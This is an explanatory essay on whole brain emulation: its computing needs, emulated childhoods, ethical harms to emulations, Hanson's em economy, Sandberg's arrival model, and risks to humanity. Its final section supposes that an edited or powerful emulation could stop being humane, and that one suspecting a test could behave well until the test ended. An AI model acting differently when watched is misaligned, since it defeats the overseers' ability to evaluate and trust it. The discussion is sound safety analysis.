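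Byrnes's later post, *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), gives an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to copy it perfectly in software struggled to run the copy at full speed on a PC a thousand times as fast. Less exact copies had worked well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s, although they usually needed special corrections for particular games. A faithful brain emulation is like the perfect copy, while the system whose computing needs Byrnes wants to estimate is more like the less exact ones. He thinks 10¹⁴ operations per second would be more than enough for that system, but nobody can write the program until someone discovers how the brain learns.

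Cotra gave the lifetime anchor only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast. She also multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts. Byrnes argues that this counts the same inefficiency twice, since Carlsmith had already converted the brain's activity into computer operations. Cotra also objected that companies could already have afforded such a training run, yet none had produced a world-changing system this way. Byrnes replies that they couldn't have used an algorithm nobody had found. The same reply works for emulation, where the missing part is an accurate model of a newborn's brain.

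The wait depends on how well programmers can divide the work among chips, as well as on the number of operations. DeepMind's AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II, used about 10²³ operations in 14 days of training. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, or about 80 subjective seconds per second of real time. Byrnes argues that a brain's work must be easy to divide, because slow neurons manage it by all working at once. Chips are about ten million times as fast as neurons, so he reasons that people could run a brain at 100 times natural speed even if they were 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing the work. The Digital Brain ran at about 1/65 of natural speed, 6,500 times slower than Byrnes's figure. His argument may show what is possible in the long run, but the measured speeds are a better guide to what engineers can do with a neuron-by-neuron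 model today.

### Whether copies could share a childhood

AI companies avoid long training times by having many copies of a model learn at once and combining the results. Byrnes asks whether a brain-like system could do the same. Suppose engineers made ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a programme about baking, a third builds a virtual sandcastle, and so on. Could the engineers then merge the copies into one model that had learned everything as well as if it had done the ten activities in turn?

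He expects a machine-learning engineer to call this routine, and a biologist to say that brains never evolved to do it and there's no reason to think it would work. His own view is in between. Some things have to be learned in order, as when a child learns multiplication before exponents. But if the subjects are different enough and the copies merge often enough, he is cautiously optimistic that 30 years of experience could fit into less than 30 years of subjective time, though he doesn't know how much less.

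One commenter on the post thinks the imagined biologist is assuming the answer. Animals can't split and merge, so they would be unable to learn from parallel experience even if their way of learning allowed it, and we can't infer anything from the fact that they don't. The commenter adds that more experience should nearly always help. Someone about to enter a maze full of traps would rather watch many other people try it first than learn only from their own attempt. The commenter also cites an image-recognition network that needed 3,000 training steps when each step used all the data, compared with 117,000 when each used a small sample. Byrnes agrees that parallel experience would be useful, but says the interesting question is whether it could cut 30 years to 15, 5, or 2.

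We can put that question in symbols. If *n* copies can share a fraction *p* of the childhood and the rest has to happen in order, the subjective time becomes

*Y*′ = *Y* × [(1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *n*]

If ten copies split half of an 18-year childhood between them, growing up would take 9.9 subjective years. Even with unlimited copies, shortening a 30-year childhood to 15 years would require half of it to be splittable, and shortening it to 2 years would require 93 per cent.

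There are good reasons to think *p* would be small for a faithful emulation. In machine learning, the copies usually start each step with identical connections, make small changes and average them. Ten copies of a brain that had lived apart for a day would have strengthened some of the same synapses in different ways and grown connections that the others lacked. Nobody knows how to combine these changes without damaging what each copy had learned. Merging more often would keep the differences small, but it might interrupt the slower processes by which brains store memories. Running copies in parallel also would not speed up maturation, because after ten copies each live for one day, their inhibitory cells are only one day older. Builders could speed up the cells' development to match the extra experience, but that would make the emulation less faithful.

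The commenter's argument is a good reason not to rule out merging for some future learning system, but a weaker reason to expect it in a copy of a biological brain, since no step in building an emulation would add the ability to merge.

### Whether anyone would raise an emulated child

Once someone has a capable adult emulation, they can copy it. Hanson made this point in 1994, using the example of a contract lawyer whose copies could start work immediately, without anyone having to raise or train them. In *The Age of Em* he therefore expects emulated children to be rare. He compares them to celebrities, because many later copies would know the details of their lives.

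Hanson expects the first scans to be of people at the peak of their careers, and later ones to be of young people who are better able to learn. He thinks that minds become less flexible as they adapt to particular surroundings, so that within a few subjective centuries an emulation could no longer compete with younger ones. An owner could restart a backup from an earlier age to regain some flexibility, but the backup's knowledge would be out of date. McCluskey likewise thinks that people who grew up as emulations would adapt better to that life than those scanned as adults, and would be more productive. He considers it fairly likely that some people will grow up this way.

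McCluskey and Hanson disagree about where the young minds would come from. McCluskey doubts that governments would permit the scanning of children. Hanson, in *How Culturally Plastic?*, replies that the economy would need only a few such scans, and that any place that allowed them would soon outcompete the rest unless the whole world agreed to a ban. He accepts that nobody would bother fighting over scanning children if emulating a brain's growth from the beginning were easy enough. But his book doesn't assume that emulating growth will be possible, because he regards it as a substantial new ability. McCluskey also expects emulated embryos to come later than scanned adults, even if the technology were slightly easier, because investors would wait longer for a return.

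Hanson expects the cost of running an emulation to be proportional to its speed, so a subjective year would cost about the same at any speed. If a million copies of the grown child go to work, each copy's share of the cost of an 18-year childhood would equal the cost of less than ten minutes of running time, which is trivial.

The delay could cost much more. Hanson predicts that an economy of emulations would double every few weeks. Suppose it doubles every month and investments elsewhere grow at the same rate. An investor who waits 6.6 days for a child to grow up then needs a return of only about 16 per cent to break even. If living people have to provide 5 per cent of the upbringing, which makes the wait 11 months, the investor needs to get back about 2,000 times the original outlay. At natural speed, no possible return would be enough. Hanson's growth rate is very speculative, and the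 delay would matter less in a slower economy. But if he is right, investors would pay for childhoods only when emulated adults could do almost all the parenting.

McCluskey expects emulations to keep some of the desires that lead people to have children now, so some would become parents without seeking a financial return. If a couple and their child all ran at 1,000 times natural speed, they would experience 18 years of family life in 6.6 days of wall-clock time.

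## Possible harms to emulations

If an emulation can feel, the people who run it could make it suffer without knowing. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a "principle of analogy" for dealing with this uncertainty. Unless they have evidence to the contrary, builders should assume that an emulation may have the same mental properties as the animal or person it copies, and treat it as they would treat that animal or person.

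### Caution in test runs

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg recalls turning off his office computer one evening and realising that he was deleting a neural network. He decided that it was simpler than the chemistry of the bacteria he stepped on as he left, but that a complex enough network might be worth caring about. He doesn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, and sees no easy way to prove it. If a program can feel, careless treatment causes it real pain, whereas a researcher who is needlessly gentle with an unfeeling program loses some time.

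Evidence could overturn the assumption. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg said that electrical activity unlike the living animal's would suggest that the model wasn't close to a real brain. If the model had something like an epileptic seizure, he would still think it probably wasn't conscious, but he would start to worry.

Under the principle, an emulated mouse would be treated roughly as a laboratory mouse already is. Researchers would need a good reason to cause pain and would have to relieve it where they could. Sandberg suggests virtual painkillers, which might work better than real ones because a programmer can leave out the pain signals. But animals learn from pain to avoid injury, and researchers couldn't test whether an emulation reproduces this learning if they left those signals out.

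Emulated animals might spare living ones, but this depends on how many runs researchers do. Suppose that an emulated mouse has a probability *p* of feeling pain, that its pain would be as bad as a living mouse's, and that researchers do *n* emulated runs in place of one live experiment. The emulation then causes less expected suffering only if

*n* × *p* < 1

If *p* is 5 per cent, up to 19 runs of the emulation would cause less expected suffering than one live experiment. A laboratory that ran 10,000 copies overnight would cause as much as 500 live experiments. In a 2013 talk reported in io9's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg also pointed out that researchers would probably have to experiment on living animals to make the emulations accurate.

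Builders will probably also try many versions of a model and keep the best. Koene (2025) lists discarding imperfect emulations among the ethical issues this raises. Under the principle of analogy, laboratories could delete an emulated mouse, since they may painlessly kill a real one at the end of an experiment, but they couldn't delete a failed version of a person. "We don't want to climb to the heavens on a pile of corpses," Sandberg says in Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one*.

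### The objection that software feels nothing

An emulation on an ordinary computer might feel nothing, as integrated information theory implies and Seth thinks likely. Following the principle of analogy would then harm people in order to protect programs. A team might delay useful research on dementia, or spend money caring for a damaged emulation that has no inner life. Philosophers have raised similar worries about AI in general. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites the concerns that giving AI systems moral consideration could harm human interests, and that it could let the people responsible for harmful software escape blame.

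Sandberg replies to the objection "it's just software" that people have no experience of being anything other than flesh and blood. Nobody has known software to suffer, but that may only be because it hasn't had the chance, and it might be capable of something even worse than suffering.

That reply shows only that software suffering is possible. A better reason for caution is that many people who have thought about the question think a computer could probably have experiences. Caviola and Saad surveyed 67 researchers, forecasters and philosophers in early 2025. The respondents' median estimate of the chance that a computer system could in principle have subjective experience was 90 per cent, and they judged brain simulations the most likely kind to have it. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who take the idea seriously. But even someone who thought a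 faithful human emulation had only a 10 per cent chance of having experiences would have a strong reason not to torture it.

The objection is more convincing when caution is expensive. Giving an emulated mouse painkillers costs almost nothing, but keeping thousands of failed human emulations running could cost a great deal, so the case for it depends much more on how likely they are to be conscious.

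Sandberg hopes that a human emulation could eventually tell researchers whether it was conscious and in pain. But a faithful emulation would give the same answer as the person it was copied from, whether or not it felt anything. Its answer would therefore be excellent evidence about which signals correspond to pain, but much weaker evidence about whether the emulation felt anything.

### Unease about virtual flies

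In September 2026, the virtual flies that appeared online made some people uneasy. Users had turned one into a cryptocurrency trader and shown another an endless feed of videos. According to Mineault, one Reddit user suggested that people were torturing the fly. Mineault replied that nobody has uploaded a fly, virtual fly brains aren't conscious, and no fly is being tormented.

His first claim is well supported because these models leave out much of a fly's biology. Sandberg would also accept gaps like these as evidence against treating the model as a fly.

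It is harder to be certain that the virtual flies aren't conscious, since nobody has established what consciousness requires or whether living flies have it. Still, someone who thinks living flies feel pain has little reason to think these models do. Even if the models were faithful, the principle of analogy would require very little of researchers, because laboratory rules place few restrictions on what they do to insects. A faithful emulation of a mouse would be a much more serious case.

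### Damaged minds and poor bodies

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger compares creating the first conscious machines to genetically engineering infants with cognitive and emotional impairments to study their development. No ethics committee would approve that. He argues that the first conscious machines might have similar impairments and be aware of them, but would have nobody on the committee to speak for them.

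His comparison suits human emulations because Sandberg expects that flawed early scans could produce brain-damaged copies. Some might have lives not worth living and be unable to say so. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's argument that if it would be wrong to switch off a person with the same condition, it would be wrong to switch off the emulation. Researchers might then have to look after many emulated "patients" with no realistic hope of a cure, long after there was nothing more to learn from them.

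Software offers some options that medicine doesn't. Researchers could pause a damaged emulation until someone learned how to repair it, or correct the model and start again from the original scan. Sandberg is unsure whether either would be permissible. Pausing seems much better than deletion if someone eventually restarts the emulation, but a laboratory that closes may never do so. Starting again from the scan may help the donor, but it doesn't help the damaged copy.

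Even a perfect copy of a brain could suffer if its body were simulated badly. For example, the brainstem monitors carbon dioxide in the blood, and a high level makes people feel that they are suffocating. If a programmer set this value too high in a virtual body, an emulation might constantly feel short of breath, even though it had no lungs and needed no oxygen. Missing signals from the body could also cause pain, since many people feel pain in a limb they have lost. An adult emulation could report these problems if its voice worked. If it woke up unable to speak or move, it might be in agony without anyone noticing, unless researchers were watching for the patterns of activity that accompany pain.

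An emulation with a comfortable body would still need something to do. Sandberg worries that a virtual world like Second Life, an early online world where people meet as cartoon figures, might be too dull to live in. Programmers can improve a dull world more easily than they can repair a damaged brain, but they would have to notice that the emulation was bored.

### Isolation, pausing and editing

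A difference in speed could isolate an emulation even if people wanted to keep it company. Suppose a researcher goes home at six on a Friday evening and accidentally leaves an emulation running at 1,000 times natural speed. By nine on Monday morning, it has experienced more than seven years alone. Sandberg asks whether emulations should have a right to run in real time so that they can take part in ordinary society. A right to choose their own speed might be better, because some would prefer the company of other fast emulations.

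Pausing an emulation causes no boredom, because it experiences no time while paused. When restarted, it would notice only that the world had changed, perhaps that its children had grown old. The main harm is the risk that no one ever restarts it, which it can do nothing about while paused.

Editing may be worse than either. An owner who wanted a more obedient worker could weaken the emulation's anger or remove its memory of having refused, and it might then sincerely agree to everything. That consent would mean little, because the owner had produced it. To judge whether an emulation was content with its life, an outsider would need a record of every change to its brain.

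Someone could also steal a copy without the victim noticing, then question it about the victim's passwords or put it to work. Lawful copying would raise problems too. Sandberg asks whether a contract or a marriage would bind both copies, whether each would be responsible for crimes committed before the split, and how an election could work if a candidate could make a thousand copies of a supporter.

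### Whether the copy is the same person

Scanning would probably destroy the brain, so a donor's choice to become an emulation depends on whether they would survive it. Sandberg compares this choice to assisted suicide with an unknown chance of success.

The main reason to doubt that an emulation would be the same person as the donor comes from imagining a harmless scan. If the donor got up afterwards and went home, most people would say that the emulation was somebody new. It is hard to see how killing the donor during the scan could turn that new person into the donor. Saqib, in *Consciousness and the Self*, gives the example of a completely paralysed person whose copy can move about in a robotic body while the original remains paralysed. It isn't clear that the copy should have any say in the original's medical care.

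The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that survival matters less than people think. In his view, what matters is that someone in the future has your memories, intentions and character, connected to yours in the right way, and more than one person could have them. Both a surviving donor and the emulation would then have what matters, and neither would have to be the only true continuation. Koene connects the assumptions behind brain emulation to Parfit's ideas. But a donor who doesn't find Parfit convincing can't settle the question by experiment, because the copy would remember being the donor whichever view is right.

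The emulation would have to live with not knowing whether it was the same person as the donor. It would remember a childhood that may have belonged to someone else, and the donor's spouse might refuse to accept it. It might also learn that it was the fourth copy and that the first three had gone mad.

### Whether deletion is death

Sandberg points out that death is bad for several connected reasons. It may involve suffering, and it permanently ends someone's experience and identity. For an emulation, some of these harms can occur without the others. If someone destroys an emulation and restores it from last night's backup, it loses only today's memories, which Sandberg calls a "partial death".

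The harm of deleting a copy would then depend on how much had happened since the last backup. If two copies had run in perfect step, deleting one would destroy no memories that the other lacked. After a day apart, deletion would destroy a day's memories, and after ten years the deleted copy would have had its own friends and plans. People who think each copy is a separate person from the start would reject this scale and consider even the first deletion a killing. The scale seems more plausible for the first few seconds, when nothing distinguishes the copies, but it has no obvious point at which deletion becomes murder.

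Restoring an emulation from a backup doesn't undo suffering. Suppose an emulation agrees to a painful and lethal experiment, knowing that researchers will delete the copy that undergoes it and restore a backup. The restored emulation won't remember the pain, but the deleted copy will still have felt it. The copy might also change its mind during the experiment, and its earlier consent would then be a poor reason to continue, as it would be for a human volunteer. Current research ethics wouldn't allow such an experiment even on a willing scientist, though Sandberg notes that ideas of acceptable risk have changed over time.

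*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* describes fast, exact reproduction as one of the most basic features of software. A single mistake in an emulation's virtual body could therefore hurt a million copies at once.

### Living in a world that others control

An emulated person with a virtual body would depend on other people for everything around them. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe the powers of the virtual world's operator as "godlike". The operator could change the person's character, cause a disaster, or reset the world to an earlier saved state. The inhabitants would have no way of knowing about the reset.

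A virtual world could still be meaningful to an emulation. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) points out that computer games and online communities already matter a great deal to people. An emulation could have real friendships and do real work in a virtual world, but it would have no assurance that the world would still exist the next day.

Chomanski (2022) argues in *Sims and Vulnerability* that this dependence is a problem even if the emulation never suffers. He starts from a definition on which one person is vulnerable to another if the first needs something that only the second can provide and is free to withhold. Air passengers depend on a pilot in this way, but they choose to fly and soon land. An emulation never agreed to its dependence, which might last its whole life.

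Chomanski illustrates this with a genie who offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a person, on the condition that the person will always carry a hidden device that can alter their personality or kill them. A man called Balthasar will control the device. Accepting the offer would be fine if everybody could be relied on to act justly, but terrible if everybody were cruel. Real people are somewhere in between, so he concludes that whether to accept depends on the institutions that restrain Balthasar.

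Sandberg suggests that emulations should own the hardware they run on, or have legal protection for it, since it is in a sense their body. Encryption or tamper-resistant machines might also help. Chomanski replies that imperfect people would have to enforce these laws too. He also doubts that licences and inspections would work, citing studies which found that child protection investigations did not improve children's wellbeing. He prefers competition, where emulations could use their earnings to hire a protection company, or choose which country to be citizens of and leave if it treated them badly.

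Competition can protect an emulation only if it is able to leave its owner. An owner could block its messages, or edit it until it no longer wanted protection. Even if the owner agreed to a move, the emulation would travel as a copy, and it couldn't be sure that the old copy had been deleted. Competition might work well for emulations that already controlled their hardware, but those most in need of help couldn't become customers. Emulated animals couldn't either, so Chomanski suggests letting people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. He admits that this would give those people a financial interest in finding abused animals.

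### Hanson and Caplan on emulated workers

Robin Hanson is more optimistic about emulations' lives. In *The Age of Em*, he expects most of them to earn barely enough to pay for their computing and spend much of their time working. But he says they need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain, sickness or sudden death. Most of their jobs would be at least modestly challenging. They would have excellent entertainment, and could retire in comfort for as long as they liked once they were no longer competitive. Since nearly all of them would be poor, poverty wouldn't bring the shame of low status. He adds that almost all humans lived near subsistence until a few hundred years ago.

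In a 2016 review for Econlib, the economist Bryan Caplan says that this last point would hardly comfort parents who learned that their child would earn a subsistence wage. He doubts Hanson's assumption that emulations are as human as anyone else, but accepts it for the sake of argument and asks why, if emulations can feel pain and fear, their owners wouldn't use both to make them work harder.

Hanson's book considers whether employers would use pain to motivate emulations. He argues that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests that it doesn't motivate skilled workers well. Caplan answers that employers avoid it because free workers would quit. Stalin's Soviet Union and Nazi Germany used pain freely on people who couldn't leave, and fear of execution strongly motivated even Stalin's nuclear scientists.

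Caplan is right that the behaviour of today's employers tells us little about owners whose workers can't quit. But torture wouldn't necessarily be common. Caplan himself expects owners to copy the most docile and hard-working people, who wouldn't need threats. Hanson, replying in the comments under the review, says that controlling emulations wouldn't always be easy, and compares it to shareholders' limited control over public companies. But an owner could delete an emulation that disobeyed, which shareholders can't do to a manager. The quality of emulated workers' lives would depend largely on whether they could refuse work, and Hanson's description of their comforts doesn't show that they could.

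### Emulated children

An adult who volunteers for scanning can read about the risks and refuse. The copy remembers agreeing to the scan but never had the chance to refuse it. The donor's consent may be enough if the copy is the same person, but if the copy is someone new, the donor has made a dangerous decision for somebody else. Either way, the copy could say afterwards whether it wanted to continue, and builders could promise in advance to respect its answer.

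A newborn can't agree or object to the experiment. No child consents to being born, but ordinary children gradually stop depending on their parents. An emulated child could reach adulthood with all the abilities of an adult and still be at the mercy of whoever ran the computer. The experiment can't be justified by arguing that the child would otherwise never have existed and that a hard life is better than none, because the same argument would excuse a couple who had a baby to make it work in their factory.

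The studies of Romanian institutions suggest that the child would need a responsive carer from the start. For an infant running at high speed, the carer would probably have to be an emulated adult who agreed to spend years as a parent. Supervision would also be difficult, because at 1,000 times natural speed about 83 subjective years would pass between the meetings of a monthly ethics committee, and the committee would miss the whole childhood.

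Failed attempts raise the hardest ethical questions. If the builders repair a faulty eight-year-old emulation by replacing it with a corrected copy saved at age two, the eight-year-old loses six years, including every friend made in that time, and a different child grows up instead. Letting both live would avoid this, but the builders would then owe the eight-year-old care for the rest of a damaged life. Raising two copies of one infant with different care would be scientifically valuable, but just as wrong as doing it to twins.

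Starting with an adult can also cause harm. Unlike a newborn, an adult has an earlier life to miss, and may lose a marriage, a home and a familiar body. Chomanski also argues that prolonged dependence is bad for adults even if it is harmless for children. On balance, starting with an adult volunteer seems much easier to defend, because the adult can describe what is wrong and the builders don't have to risk an entire childhood to find out whether the model works.

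### Calls for a moratorium

In 2021 Metzinger proposed a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He fears what he calls a second explosion of negative phenomenology, meaning a vast increase in unpleasant experience. The first came with the evolution of complex animals. *The problem of artificial suffering*, a forum post about his argument, explains how a second could happen. A system with a model of itself may treat its preferences as part of that self. If something thwarts those preferences, the system may experience states it wants to escape but can't, possibly including some worse than anything people know.

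The philosopher John Basl recommends milder steps to reduce the risk. Chomanski opposes a complete ban because society would lose the benefits of emulation, and unscrupulous people might do the work on a black market.

Caviola and Saad asked their experts about a shorter moratorium on digital minds, lasting until 2040. The experts were divided but leaned slightly in favour. Supporters wanted more time to prepare. Opponents feared that a delay would hold back protective measures, or that the first digital minds would arrive later, when more was at stake.

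The experts' median estimates of the probability that the first digital mind would have arrived were 20 per cent by 2030, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100. These figures cover any computer system with experiences and at least roughly a human's capacity for wellbeing, so they are not forecasts of brain emulation specifically. The experts thought the first digital mind would most likely come from machine learning, and some of them expected brain emulation only in the distant future. When Caviola and Saad asked whether digital minds would have good lives overall, opinion again leaned only slightly towards yes, but the experts had been told to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system.

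A ban until 2050 might do little to delay human emulation, since few people expect it much sooner. It would affect work with mice more, because a faithful mouse emulation might come earlier and researchers hope to learn from this work which details a human emulation would need.

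## Possible dangers to humanity

An emulation could be much more powerful than its original without being more intelligent. Its owner could copy it, run it faster than a living brain and restore it from an old backup. A million copies of a good lawyer could take on a million times as many cases as she can, and even more if they ran at high speed.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes what an owner could do with copies willing to be deleted. People work best when they are rested and interested, so an owner could save an emulation in that state, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. The owner could also teach thousands of copies the same skill in different ways and make the next generation from whichever copy learned it best.

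A ruler could use similar methods to obtain loyal officials. Shulman suggests that the ruler could identify loyal emulations by testing them in staged situations and observing their software directly. Copies of one loyal emulation could fill an army, a civil service and a police force, with perhaps one officer for every resident. Experience might change the copies' views, but the ruler could regularly replace each one with a fresh copy from the same saved state. Shulman points out that such a force could defend a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent totalitarian regime.

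Freedom from ageing adds to this danger. The careers charity 80,000 Hours warns that people who never age or die could lock in a society's values for a very long time. But such a regime would have weaknesses. Hanson expects minds to lose flexibility after about a subjective century, and officers whom the ruler reset every week would know nothing of the previous week except what they had written down. A lie that fooled one would probably fool them all. These weaknesses might bring the regime down if it had capable rivals, but would matter less if it had none.

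### Hanson's economy of emulations

Hanson's *The Age of Em* describes a world in which emulations are the first cheap human-level AI. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he says that most emulations would be copies of the few hundred most suitable people. Many would work for only a few hours and then end or retire. Emulations would live in a few very dense cities and leave the rest of the Earth to humans, at least for a while. All humans would quickly have to retire.

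Wages fall in this scenario because employers can copy workers. Suppose an accountant earns 30 dollars an hour, and the computer for an equally good emulated accountant costs 3 dollars an hour. Anyone who makes another copy gains 27 dollars an hour, so people keep making copies until competition brings the wage down to about 3 dollars, which no human can live on. In Hanson's earlier model, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, machines raise wages at first because they make people more productive at the jobs machines can't do. Wages fall once machines can do most jobs themselves.

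Hanson nevertheless expects humans to be rich as a group, presumably because they would own part of an economy that he suggests might double every few weeks. But anyone whose only asset was their ability to work would lose their income, and Hanson advises people to have other assets or insurance. *Superintelligence 18*, a reading guide to a book by Nick Bostrom, reports Bostrom's less optimistic view that biological humans might be poor in such a world. In a further exchange on Econlib (2016), Bryan Caplan complains that Hanson writes almost nothing about biological humans in his book, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to know how dangerous emulations would be to them.

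Humans would also depend on emulations to respect their property. Hanson says that the age of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it. Emulations running at 1,000 times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, and few property systems have lasted that long.

Besides the technology, this picture assumes that computing is cheap, enough emulations agree to be copied, and governments don't restrict copying much. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, expects more regulation than Hanson does. He also describes how competition could change what emulations want without anyone intending it. Emulations that don't mind creating copies that last an hour, or that think a life with little leisure is worth living, would get more of the work and so make more copies. Oesterheld says such arguments should shift our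 estimates by a few percentage points at most.

Another assumption is that other kinds of AI don't arrive first. Hanson asked AI researchers with at least 20 years in their field how far it had come towards human-level ability in that time. They typically answered 5 to 10 per cent, which implies that reaching human-level ability would take two to four centuries in total. This estimate was an important reason for studying a world where emulations come first, but it now looks badly wrong because AI has since advanced so quickly.

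### A race between states

Shulman worries that competition between countries could undermine regulation. If a country that let companies copy and delete emulations freely grew as fast as Hanson predicts, a more cautious country would soon fall behind and might give up its own rules to avoid being dominated. The same pressure could lead companies to modify emulated brains in ways that raised output but carried some risk of insanity or altered values.

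He also thinks such a country would be more willing to go to war. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy the enemy, but retaliation would kill 90 per cent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would see this as a catastrophe. Emulations that cared only about their group's aims might see it as a temporary loss of copies, which they could replace once they had built new computers.

It is uncertain whether emulations would think this way. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. It is much harder to accept your own deletion for the sake of a copy that already exists. But an employer would need only one skilled person who accepted this, and could then make as many copies of that person as it wanted.

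In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson separates two arguments in Shulman's paper. The first is that evolution generally favours groups whose members share values, because they coordinate better. The second is that emulations could form such groups especially easily. The second is more convincing, because if the benefits of shared values always outweighed the drawbacks, we might expect many more animals to live like ants.

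Copies could also make it easier to keep the peace. Two states that distrust each other could form a joint inspection team that includes copies loyal to each side, and regularly restore the inspectors to an earlier state so that they take no secrets home. Shulman thinks this might make it possible to enforce treaties that would otherwise fail.

### Eckersley and Sandberg on what would make emulation safer

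In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that the danger probably depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. They think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because computers would be slower and society would have more time to adjust. They suggest, less confidently, that it might also be safer if researchers scanned brains before fully understanding them, because there would then be more emulations at the start.

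They also connect the danger to computer security. If owners can protect their computing time, emulation seems comparatively safe. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to upset the balance of power between states, because a state that was good at breaking into computers could steal emulations and run them on other people's machines, gaining a large workforce without building anything.

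Whether researchers should publish their methods and code also depends on security. Eckersley and Sandberg think openness would make emulation safer if researchers can secure the computers that run emulations, and might make it more dangerous if they can't. They tentatively favour openness, because there are some arguments that security is achievable.

Eckersley's later comments make that recommendation look weaker. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015*, he said that engineers would need to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. Attackers can learn secrets from a chip's power use or the time it takes to run a program, and many devices contain smaller computers with designs from the 1980s and 1990s. The case for openness depends on engineers rebuilding the hardware before emulations arrive, which they haven't yet done.

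### When emulation might arrive

The model that Sandberg published in 2014 shows why the order matters. It assumes that emulation needs sufficiently cheap computing, a way to scan a whole brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model. The arrival date is therefore the latest of three dates:

*T* = max(*T*_computing, *T*_scanning, *T*_neuroscience)

The program picks each date at random within limits that Sandberg chose. It also picks a level of detail, usually close to the electrophysiology level, and a computing budget between a million and a billion dollars. Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning starts within 30 years and then takes about a decade. In the model, the price of computing falls quickly at first and then levels off. Sandberg ran the program 100,000 times, and repeated the exercise with an earlier set of data on computer prices.

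| Result | Main data | Earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| Median arrival date, if emulation arrives | 2064 | 2059 |
| Middle half of arrival dates | 2053–2080 | 2047–2074 |
| Chance of arrival before 2040 | 2.4% | 10% |
| Computing arrives last | 56% | 32% |
| Scanning arrives last | 8% | 17% |
| Neuroscience arrives last | 35% | 51% |
| Computing never becomes cheap enough | 20% | 51% |

If sufficient computing power is the last requirement to be met, the world will have plenty of warning. Researchers will already have emulated small animals, and the first human emulation will use up a project's whole budget. If the neuroscience is finished last, a breakthrough could come when computers are already far more powerful than necessary and most people think the field has stalled. In roughly the most extreme quarter of such cases, a million dollars would pay for several billion emulations from the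 start. Sandberg isn't sure how seriously to take these cases.

Changing only the price data raises the chance that computing never becomes cheap enough from 20 to 51 per cent. Sandberg says that the predictions need "a great deal of salt", since his model mostly combines his own guesses. The model is more useful for comparing a slow arrival with a sudden one than for choosing a date. It also gives a reason to speed up neuroscience, because emulation can't arrive without warning if the brain model is ready before the computers are.

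### Whether the research is itself dangerous

Opponents of emulation research think that speeding up the neuroscience would be a mistake. They expect researchers to learn how the brain works gradually, and to model single neurons accurately over long periods or discover the cortex's learning rule long before anyone can emulate a whole person. AI companies could use that knowledge to build more capable systems that lack human motives. They argue that only a complete emulation would provide the safety benefit, so a project that got most of the way and stopped would only do harm.

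Two ways around this problem look unpromising. A project could try to copy the brain without understanding it, but it would almost certainly have to build and test partial models along the way. It could instead copy only the fast electrical signals and leave out plasticity, the changes in the brain that make learning possible. But that emulation might behave like a person for only a minute or so, and language models can already do much of what it could do.

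Opponents also object to using machine learning to fill gaps in the model. A program that learned to replace a missing mechanism might be just as useful without being human. The resulting emulation could seem like the original for 30 seconds and then slowly become something else as it learned.

Other researchers who fear advanced AI support mapping the brain's wiring. They argue that AI companies would benefit most from knowing how the cortex learns, but that its circuits are similar enough throughout for small studies to have already revealed most of what a map could show. A whole-brain map would add more about the areas that control innate drives, such as loneliness and perhaps compassion. These areas contain a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and biologists characterise about ten a year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. Knowing how these groups work might help engineers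 give an AI kinder motives.

Both sides accept that by the time a project came close to a true human emulation, it would already have produced dangerous knowledge. They disagree over whether to delay advanced AI as long as possible or to accept a small risk of speeding it up to make it safer.

The evidence so far is thin. Opponents admit that AI has borrowed little from neuroscience, but say this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced far enough. If they are right, their main prediction hasn't been tested yet. The fly's wiring did help a trained network learn to control a virtual fly, but that wiring evolved to control a fly's body. The argument seems strong against research on how the cortex learns, and much weaker against mapping alone.

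### Whether a copy would stay humane

The argument that emulations would be a safer kind of AI assumes that they would keep human motives. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon calls emulations "a relatively known quantity", since people can prepare for something like a human before it exists. 80,000 Hours adds that our long experience of understanding people might help us notice when an emulation was going wrong.

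That experience is useful only while the emulation remains like a person. An emulated brain's wiring would be no easier to read than an AI's, so an observer would mostly have to judge the emulation by what it said and did. Frontal lobe damage can badly impair someone's judgement and concern for others while leaving their intelligence test scores nearly normal. A small error in the emulation could cause similar impairment without showing up in tests of ability.

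Deliberate changes to an emulation are riskier still. Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that changing one part affects many others, and warns that an edited brain could quickly become inhuman. If an emulation edited itself to become smarter, the edit might also change which further edits it wanted.

Even an unaltered copy could behave badly if it had enough power. Plenty of people are cruel or selfish, and 80,000 Hours says human motives might not survive in a strange digital environment. A donor's decent life is good evidence that a copy would treat its colleagues well, but it reveals much less about how the copy would behave in command of a million copies of itself. Testers could put a saved copy through the same temptation many times with small variations, which nobody can do with a human candidate for office. But they would have to make the power seem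 real, and an emulation that suspected a test could behave well until it was over.

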